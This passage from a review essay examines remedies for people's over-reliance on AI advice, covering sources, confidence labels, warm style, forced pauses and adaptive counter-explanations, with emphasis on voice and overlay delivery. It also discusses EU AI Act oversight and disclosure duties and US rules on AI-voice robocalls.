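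The wrong answers would have to be harmless or concern invented cases, and the researchers would have to correct them at the end. Participants might check less when they risk only a lost bonus than when they risk taking the wrong painkiller. But this should affect all three groups, so comparing them would still show whether listeners accept more errors than readers.

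## Sources, hedges and forced checking as remedies for over-reliance

Researchers have tried to reduce over-reliance by adding sources and explanations to advice, stating how confident the system is, and making people stop before they accept an answer. They have mostly tested these remedies on screens, where the advice stays in view while people decide. For overlays, designers developed scene-linked symbology to counter attention capture, but it doesn't help people judge whether a marker points to the right object.

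A remedy improves discernment if it lowers the rate of following wrong advice (F_wrong) by more than it lowers the rate of following right advice (F_right).

### Sources and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and the researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves.

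The last column of the table subtracts agreement with wrong answers from agreement with right ones.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Discernment is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

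Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, explanations raised agreement more for right answers, but when sources were present, explanations raised it by 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 points for wrong ones. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

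Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one for every question that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still usually ended up with the wrong answer, but they were right more often than people who had sources and didn't click (37.0% of the time compared with 24.2%). People chose whether to click, so some of the gap may be because more careful people clicked. Sources also raised people's average confidence when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

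People describe themselves as more diligent than this. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026), only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers.

Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of their twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not (p = 0.002). The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

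A contradiction like this would be easier to miss in speech, because a listener has to remember the "two-thirds" claim and divide one population by the other while the voice continues. A transcript would let listeners go back and compare the statements as readers can, if they looked at it.

Length is another obstacle to speaking explanations aloud. Kim and colleagues' explanations were up to 180 words long, which would take about 72 seconds to hear at 150 words a minute. Participants who could read the explanation spent about 64 seconds on the whole question, including their decision. A spoken assistant would therefore have to cut something, and these results suggest cutting the explanation before the source.

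A voice assistant has to name its source within the sentence, as in "according to the national health service". Because Gaiser and Utz's listeners did not rate unsourced answers lower, an assistant would have to say aloud that it has no source in order to warn people. It could send a link to their phone so that they can check a source, but if most people don't click a link right below the answer, even fewer will probably pick up another device to open one. Some of the eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see the passage that supported a claim, and an assistant could read such a passage aloud. This would take a few seconds and show whether the source supports the claim, provided that the assistant quotes it accurately.

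In an overlay, the closest equivalent is a picture of the target beside the arrow, so the wearer can compare the picture with the marked object. The block experiment by Warden and colleagues did not include an arrow with a picture beside it.

### Confidence labels and hedges

In their main experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence through signs such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence advising the reader to double-check. Others had source icons or no indicator.

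People who saw a confidence label rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average when the label showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Average ratings were also 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The label's effect was about the same for right and wrong answers.

The researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the labels carried no information about which answers were right. A real system's labels could be more informative. If the effects of correctness and confidence add up, as they seem to here, labelling every right answer "high" and every wrong one "low" would widen the gap in ratings from about 0.15 to 0.3 points, which is still small on a five-point scale. Getting every label backwards would remove the gap.

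After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust. Trust fell further when the chatbot had shown high confidence, so Warren and colleagues suggest that systems should err on the side of caution. Participants only gave ratings, so the experiment can't show whether a label would stop anyone from taking the wrong dose.

The interviews also suggest that people understand confidence differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked, so there was no need to verify anything. Someone who reads a label this way will check less because of the label.

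A hedge expresses uncertainty in words instead of a percentage. Sunnie Kim, who led the experiment on sources, had tested hedges with medical questions in the 2024 paper *I'm Not Sure, But...*, where participants could also consult other sources. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, cite it as evidence that first-person hedging can make people rely less on a chatbot's answers. Warren and colleagues add that the effect depended heavily on the phrasing. According to *The Decision to Verify*, participants in Kim's hedging experiment who had the AI still answered less accurately than those without it, though searching the web helped them.

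Hedges are already words, so they are easy to move into speech, but a listener who misses a "probably" can't glance back at it. An assistant could put the hedge next to the doubtful claim and repeat it at the end. Changing the delivery may not be enough, since the voice in Stokes and colleagues' salting experiment slowed down on hedges and its listeners still made more errors than readers. When an authoritative voice says "I'm not sure", some people may also respond more to the voice than to the words, as Zhang and colleagues' results on authoritative voices would suggest. Testing this would require playing the same hedge in a confident and a doubtful voice.

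One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees suggested highlighting the less certain parts of an answer instead of scoring the whole answer. In an overlay, a designer could draw uncertain markers as dashed outlines. People would have to learn what the outlines meant, and many of these outlines at once would clutter the view.

### A warm style

Designers can also leave out features that make advice more persuasive without making it more accurate. *The Decision to Verify* tested one such feature, a warm style, on 199 people. They answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that gave the right answer to three. For half the participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The others got the same facts in neutral wording.

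The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). The estimate for right answers was nearly the same, at 1.9 times the odds, but just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The researchers emphasise the effect on wrong answers, but the two estimates are so close that warmth may have made people agree more with everything, as one would expect of a social response.

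When the warm chatbot was wrong, more people agreed with it, but accuracy did not fall detectably (p = 0.35). This is possible because each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another.

By contrast, in the experiment reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither a warm style nor references to the user's background detectably changed reliance, while people's knowledge of AI and their agreeableness did predict it. A neutral style is therefore an easy precaution with an uncertain benefit, and it may also make people less likely to follow good advice.

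For spoken advice, a designer would have to neutralise the voice as well as the script, because a cheerful voice can make plain wording sound warm and a flat voice may make "Amazing question!" sound sarcastic.

### Making people stop and check

Offering people a way to check AI advice doesn't help those who never use it. *The Decision to Verify* gave participants a web-search button under the chatbot and used a browser extension to record the pages they opened. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, while 63 never did. Whether people checked depended far more on the person than on the question. Consulting another AI was associated with higher accuracy, but opening web pages was not, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results were misleading.

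Some researchers have therefore tried to make people think before they can accept advice, using methods they call cognitive forcing functions. They usually cite *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) summarise its finding as less over-reliance but more effort. Zheng and colleagues note that people also tend to rate such interventions less favourably, which gives companies a reason not to use them.

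A forced pause is the simplest remedy. Srinivasan and Thomason had people answer two-option science questions and then rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was above 8, the next piece of advice came with a ten-second wait and a request to consider it carefully, which reduced over-reliance. When trust was below 5, a message saying the AI was thinking appeared for ten seconds before the advice, but people did not use the advice any better.

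The advice stayed on the screen during the wait. A spoken assistant that fell silent for ten seconds would leave listeners with only their memory of what it said, so it would need to replay the advice or show a transcript. An optional replay might not be enough, because listeners in the salting experiment usually didn't use it. An overlay could hold back its marker until the wearer had searched alone for a few seconds, but this would use up much of the time the marker saves.

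Another method is to ask people questions. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested this and five other kinds of support with 108 people choosing meals for someone with diabetes. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and then saw it again with one kind of support. When the suggestion was wrong, people gave up 94 of the 203 right answers they had started with before they saw any support.

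The support that asked people questions did not detectably improve accuracy (p = 0.30). People also rated the questions lower than a written explanation for ease and usefulness (3.85 against 5.44), and they trusted the system less and felt less comfortable with it. The paper is inconsistent about how trust changed over the session. Its text reports a significant fall after the questions, but its table lists that fall under a chart of past performance and shows no significant fall for the questions. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, but it gives no good evidence that questions from the AI improve calibration.

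The timing and subject of a question seem to matter. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people plan purchases and outings with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. These people then spent less time on its answer and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke one of the stated requirements. They were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the plan it had asked about. They felt better understood but reported no more trust in general, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the change.

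The assistant asked people what they wanted before there was anything to check. Zheng and colleagues mention an earlier study in which questions that prompted people to reason about an answer helped them spot flawed claims. For the smart lock, once the person has the answer, a checking question might be "You need this installed within a week. Does the delivery date allow that?"

This distinction matters for voice assistants because asking for missing details is a natural part of spoken conversation. If Zheng and colleagues' result carries over to speech, an assistant that asks about someone's tastes will make its later mistakes harder to catch. A spoken checking question would need to repeat the relevant detail of the answer, since the listener may have forgotten it.

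Even when a pause or question prompts people to check an answer, they may be unable to find the mistake. In Zheng and colleagues' pilot study, six of 21 people spotted an answer that broke a stated requirement, and only one spotted an answer that contradicted its own source.

### Adapting to how much the user trusts the system

Constant warnings are tiring, so Srinivasan and Thomason also tried adding information only when a person's trust was very high or very low. When trust was above 8, the assistant added a counter-explanation, a reason its answer might be wrong. For example, it might propose bronchitis and then mention another possible diagnosis. When trust was below 5, it gave an explanation supporting its answer.

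After several experiments with a simulated assistant, the researchers tested this with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions. Each group had 30 people.

| When the person's trust was | What the researchers measured | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | Followed wrong advice | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 | Rejected right advice | 65.1% | 44.4% |
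| Above 8 or below 5 | Chose the right answer | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The first two rows count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each question had two options, so anyone who disagreed with wrong advice had first answered correctly. Even with the counter-explanation, trusting users gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 42% of the time. The groups were small and people reached extreme levels of trust on only some questions, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

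Showing counter-explanations all the time helped less. With a simulated assistant that overstated its confidence, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examine counter-explanations less closely when they always appear.

An adaptive assistant has to know how much the user trusts it. Participants reported their trust after every question, just after learning whether they and the AI had been right. Everyday users are unlikely to give such reports or get such feedback. The researchers tried instead to estimate trust from session records, using measures such as the AI's recent accuracy. The best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with reported trust, and no method was good at identifying moments of very high or very low trust.

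A voice assistant could ask for a rating aloud, but asking after every answer would be tedious, and people may give kinder ratings to the machine that asks for them. The counter-explanation would be easy to say, as in "It's probably a sprain, but if you can't put weight on it, it could be a fracture." But a listener would have to remember both possibilities, and Munz and Morwitz found that people have trouble comparing options by ear. The assistant could instead give the counter-explanation whenever a mistake would be serious, however much the user trusts it. People should then hear it rarely enough to keep paying attention, though this is a guess that the experiments did not test.

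### Showing the parts of the advice

Many systems combine several kinds of information into one recommendation. Mishra and colleagues tested whether people use the recommendation better when they can see what each kind of information suggested. Their 240 participants judged whether used cars in German listings were reasonably priced. The AI's overall verdict was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only this verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications.

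| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Followed wrong advice | 58.1% | 64.2% |
| Discernment (points) | 11.7 | 10.5 |

People followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points (not statistically significant, p = 0.07) because the AI was fairly accurate. By the break-even formula, the separate verdicts would help only if the AI was right more than 6.1 / (4.9 + 6.1), or about 55%, of the time.

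The change came from cases in which the two verdicts agreed. In those cases, people followed right advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, but they also followed wrong advice 75.0% of the time instead of 62.5%. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was no more likely to be right when the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference.

People seem to have treated the two verdicts as independent evidence, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes. Outside the experiment, agreement between separate sources often does indicate that a system is right, so relying on agreement was not unreasonable. But participants got no feedback, so they could not learn that it was useless here.

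Mishra and colleagues also gave some participants written explanations. These raised the rate of following right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the rate of following wrong advice barely changed (60.0% and 62.3%). This was a better result than the separate verdicts produced. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added explanations to answers without sources, but the opposite when the answers already had sources. The two experiments therefore don't settle whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

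A spoken version of the separate verdicts might be even more persuasive, because a listener would hear the same conclusion three times. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the parts only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict. This would suit speech, since the assistant could usually be brief and, when the parts conflict, say something like "The photos look fine, but the mileage is high for this price." It would work only if errors are more likely when the parts conflict, which designers would have to check for each system. The same caution applies to an overlay that marks one object with both an arrow and an outline. If one detector controls both, their agreement gives the wearer no evidence that the detector is correct.

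### A simulation of spoken explanations

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability*, compared spoken and written explanations directly, but with a computer model instead of participants. They generated 360 artificial cases and assumed how much a user would retain and how much effort it would take. Their measure of how efficiently people understand an explanation is

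efficiency = *I* / (*αD* + *βH*)

where *I* is the share of the information that the user retains, *D* the duration of the explanation, *H* the complexity of the message, and *α* and *β* are weights. Text was more efficient in the simulation. Speech scored better on calibration, which the model measures as the average gap between the user's trust *T* and the system's accuracy *Q*:

calibration error = average of |*T* − *Q*|

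Both results depend on the model's assumptions. Speech usually takes longer than reading, so with similar weights it will be less efficient unless people retain more of it. The model also assumes that a voice may raise trust without making the system more accurate. If a system is right 80% of the time, a voice that raises trust by 0.1 cuts the calibration error from 0.2 to 0.1 when readers' trust is 0.6, but raises it from zero to 0.1 when their trust is already 0.8. Speech was better calibrated because of where the simulated users' trust started, so this result is not evidence about real listeners.

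The model is more useful as a list of things to measure. An experiment could replace its assumed values by testing how much of an explanation people remember after hearing or reading it, and by comparing their trust with how often the system is right.

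## Legal duties of disclosure and human oversight

Some lawmakers have tried to reduce over-reliance by regulating how AI systems present themselves and how people supervise them. In the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, Article 14 concerns people who oversee high-risk systems, and Article 50 concerns anyone who deals with an AI system directly. The United States has a narrower rule about synthetic voices in automated phone calls.

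### What the two articles require

The EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically. The Act emphasizes this for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

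Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider can build human oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must make it possible for overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, but the article doesn't limit how often they may accept wrong advice.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the purpose is to help people make informed decisions, avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

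An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties but left the duty to inform people in place.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio, for new systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Add the same marks, for systems already on the market by then | 2 December 2026 |
| Enable oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
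| Enable oversight of high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review reports the 2027 date. The 2028 date comes from an account of the political agreement behind the amendment by MedTech Europe, an industry association. The association had wanted to handle the high-risk requirements entirely through the medical-device rules, but its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that medical technologies will stay under the Act. This could still change. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a proposed revision of the device rules would make them the primary framework.

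### A spoken assistant for a nurse

In a hypothetical case, a hospital nurse asks an AI assistant through an earpiece what dose of a drug to give a patient, and it answers in a human-sounding voice. The patient's chart is on a screen at the nurses' station. Software that recommends treatment generally counts as a medical device in the EU, so the assistant would probably be classed as high-risk.

Article 50 would probably not require the assistant to tell the nurse anything. The Commission's examples of systems that are obviously artificial include those meant only for trained health professionals, to support diagnosis and suggest treatments. The nurse surely knows that the assistant is a machine. But Gaiser and Utz's participants also knew that the answers they heard came from a smart speaker, and they were still worse than people who read them at telling true answers from false ones.

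The exemption would no longer be safe if patients could talk to the assistant too, for example through a speaker by the bed. The Commission says a human-sounding voice makes the artificial nature of a system less obvious, and that providers can't rely on the exemption if vulnerable members of the public may use the system. The notice would then have to meet several conditions:

- **Voice:** The assistant would state at the start that it is AI. A tone alone would not be enough.
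- **Wording:** "I'm your ward assistant" would be too vague, because a patient could take it to mean a person. The assistant would also have to give a clear answer to anyone who asked what it was. Because it gives health advice, the Commission thinks it would probably need to repeat the notice from time to time.
- **Screen:** A label near the place where the conversation appears would be good practice, but a line in the terms of use would not be enough.

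A separate duty requires synthetic speech to carry machine-readable marks. The Commission exempts live speech that nobody records, if marking is not technically feasible and listeners know that the voice is AI. A hospital that kept recordings to investigate mistakes could lose the exemption. The marks would not help a nurse judge a dose, because only software can read them.

Article 14 concerns the advice more directly but is less specific. The provider would have to explain the assistant's weaknesses, for example that it makes more errors with children's doses, but could do so in training, on the screen or aloud. If the assistant gave a spoken warning about automation bias after every answer, nurses would probably stop paying attention to it. The Commission raises a similar worry about notices that people see too often.

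The article doesn't mention tone, pace or accent. Zhang and colleagues found that an authoritative voice made participants much more likely to choose the option it promoted, so a regulator could argue that such a voice undermines awareness, though the text doesn't settle the question. The article doesn't require a transcript either, but one would make the output easier to interpret, especially if it showed the patient's weight and the source of the dose.

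The duty to provide a way of stopping the system is also awkward to apply to an AI adviser. A machine can halt in a safe position, but an assistant that is stopped while reading out a dose leaves the nurse with half an instruction. A sensible design would finish or withdraw the answer before stopping.

The choice of overseer also matters. If the hospital assigns the task to a pharmacist who reviews the day's records, Article 14 protects the pharmacist's awareness, but the nurse could still act on a wrong dose before the pharmacist reads about it.

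If a company launched the earpiece today, neither duty would help the nurse much. Article 50 applies but probably exempts the assistant, and the oversight duty doesn't apply to medical devices until 2028. The existing device rules would still apply. Gilbert, an expert quoted in Medical Device Network, thinks some of the Act's new requirements for medical devices "should not be left in prolonged hiatus" and that human oversight is particularly important.

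### The US rule on artificial voices

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice suggested that they skip the state's primary election. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) unanimously ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The Act generally requires callers to get a person's consent before using an artificial or prerecorded voice in an automated call to a cellphone. According to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence*, the FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the message.

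The restriction on calls with artificial voices depends on the delivery channel, because it does not cover a volunteer who reads out the same script. It also works differently from a label, because someone who never gets the call doesn't have to judge whether the voice is real. Most listeners in Lavan and colleagues' study could not do this reliably with cloned voices.

The ruling's legal force has since weakened. In *McLaughlin v. McKesson*, a 2025 case about faxes, the Supreme Court decided that district courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act, as the law firm Steptoe explains. A judge could now decide independently whether a cloned voice is "artificial". TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that callers still need consent. That seems right, since the statute itself restricts artificial voices, and it would be hard to argue that a computer-generated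 voice isn't one.

In February 2026, a federal appeals court used this freedom to reject the FCC's requirement that telemarketers get written consent for such calls and held that spoken consent is enough, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC’s Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*.

The FCC may also create its own exception. The Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked it to waive the consent requirement for political calls to cellphones, including those with AI voices. Callers would have to limit the number of calls and let people opt out. Swenson (2026) reports in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that the group argues the calls would reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Swenson that campaigns would use the technology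 to deceive voters. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed the request as pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

### Whether a label changes reliance or only liking

Article 50 rests on the assumption that people who know they are dealing with AI will better judge how much to trust it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested how people respond to knowing this, though not whether it improves their judgement. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to contact them. The description varied in whether they would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and in whether the aim was to inform or persuade them.

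The table shows how much the ratings changed, on seven-point scales, when the contact was a chatbot.

| Rating | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Threat to their freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
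| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |

With the notice, people liked the chatbot less but were just as willing to talk to it. The samples were large enough that a change in willingness of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely in either country. Acceptability fell by about 0.4 standard deviations. A campaign that judged the notice by people's complaints would overestimate how many voters it would lose.

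Telling people that the campaign wanted to persuade them had several times the effect of the chatbot on one rating, the perceived threat to their freedom, which rose by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in the United Kingdom. A notice about whose interests an adviser serves might therefore make people more wary than a notice that it is a machine. The Commission's guidelines partly cover this, since AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they act.

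Participants only imagined the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether they would have changed their minds. Other experiments on behaviour had mixed results. In Fan and Liu's small study, listeners who believed the speaker was AI were less willing to follow its advice. Chinese loan customers renewed much less often when a chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot. But in Schanke and colleagues' money game, people joined about as often whether or not they knew their partner was AI.

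None of these experiments gave people both right and wrong advice, so they can't show whether a label sharpens discernment. There is little reason to expect that it would, because "this is AI" is equally true of a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose that a label lowers F_right and F_wrong by 15 percentage points each and that 90% of the advice is right. In a choice between two options, accuracy would change by

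−0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.15 = −0.12

so people would make 12 more mistakes in every 100 decisions. A label could help more if people already knew what kinds of mistakes AI makes, because they could then check the right parts of the answer.

The best argument for disclosure is that people have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a person, even if they would make the same decision either way. A woman who confides in a warm voice on a helpline has reason to feel cheated if she later learns that the voice was synthetic. The disclosure rule also helps people who can't recognise a synthetic voice by ear, and regulators can check compliance by listening. Providers that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

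Fraudsters are the least likely to comply with disclosure duties. If honest companies always disclose that a caller is a machine, listeners may start to assume that any caller who makes no such disclosure is human. Disclosure can also give companies an excuse to keep a voice's persuasive features, since they can say the user was told.

### Whether overseers catch errors

An overseer improves on the system's own accuracy only if they correct more wrong advice than they reject right advice. In a choice between two options, that means

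(1 − *p*) × (1 − F_wrong) > *p* × (1 − F_right)

where *p* is again the share of advice that is right. Suppose that the nurse's assistant is right 95% of the time and that the nurse follows 40% of its wrong advice. In 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong and the nurse catches 30 of them. The nurse must then reject fewer than 30 of the 950 right answers, or about 3%, to do better than the assistant alone.

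People in experiments often fall short of effective oversight. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, participants who judged used-car prices and saw only the AI's overall verdict were right about 63% of the time, 12 percentage points less than if they had always agreed with it. But they were not trained overseers and got no feedback.

Average accuracy is also the wrong measure when some mistakes are much worse than others. A nurse who rejects a right dose usually loses a few minutes checking with the pharmacist, while a nurse who accepts a wrong one may kill the patient. Even if the nurse in the example rejected 15% of the right answers, or about 143 in every 1,000 answers overall, the oversight would be worthwhile if catching one wrong dose were worth more than avoiding five needless checks. The nurse may also know things that the assistant doesn't, such as that the patient has just vomited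 the last tablet, but can use that knowledge only if free to refuse the advice. This is the strongest case for Article 14, including its requirement that overseers be able to disregard the system.

The weak point is the assumption that awareness leads people to catch errors. Warden and colleagues warned every student who would get some wrong cues, but these students still usually chose the wrong object when the arrow misled them. Long's pilots had also read that the guidance might be faulty, and they corrected their course once they saw the runway. Neither experiment gave faulty guidance to people without a warning, so the warnings may have helped in both. But the pilots could see the runway, which contradicted the guidance, whereas the students had to compare the object with a picture they could no longer see.

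A nurse who hears "fifty milligrams" while walking to the bed is in much the same position as those students. Displaying the usual dose range next to the patient's chart would probably help more than telling the nurse about automation bias. Article 14 allows a provider to display the range, but a provider could also argue that a training session on automation bias satisfies the duty.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also criticises the duty. It finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce, and argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. In the invented hospital, a nurse with twelve patients has less time to check than a nurse with four, and the earpiece's maker doesn't decide how many nurses work the shift.

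Critics can also argue that oversight duties do harm. A hospital may buy a system it would otherwise have rejected because it believes that having a human involved makes the system safe. When something goes wrong, the hospital can blame the nurse for not catching an error that most people would have missed. This objection is strongest where the law requires only that a person could step in.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker accepts 40% of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 16% of them. If the same resemblances fool both checkers, both could accept as many as 40%. A hospital that applied the same idea to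 drug doses would need the second nurse to work out the dose before hearing the assistant's answer.

Regulators could instead ask providers to measure what overseers do. A provider would run a trial in which it inserted known errors into the advice, delivered it through the earpiece, and reported how many errors nurses caught and how much correct advice they rejected. The provider could then compare the earpiece with a screen and use whichever made nurses better at telling right doses from wrong ones. The trial would have to include interruptions and a normal workload, since nurses in a quiet room with nothing else to do would probably catch more errors than nurses on a ward.
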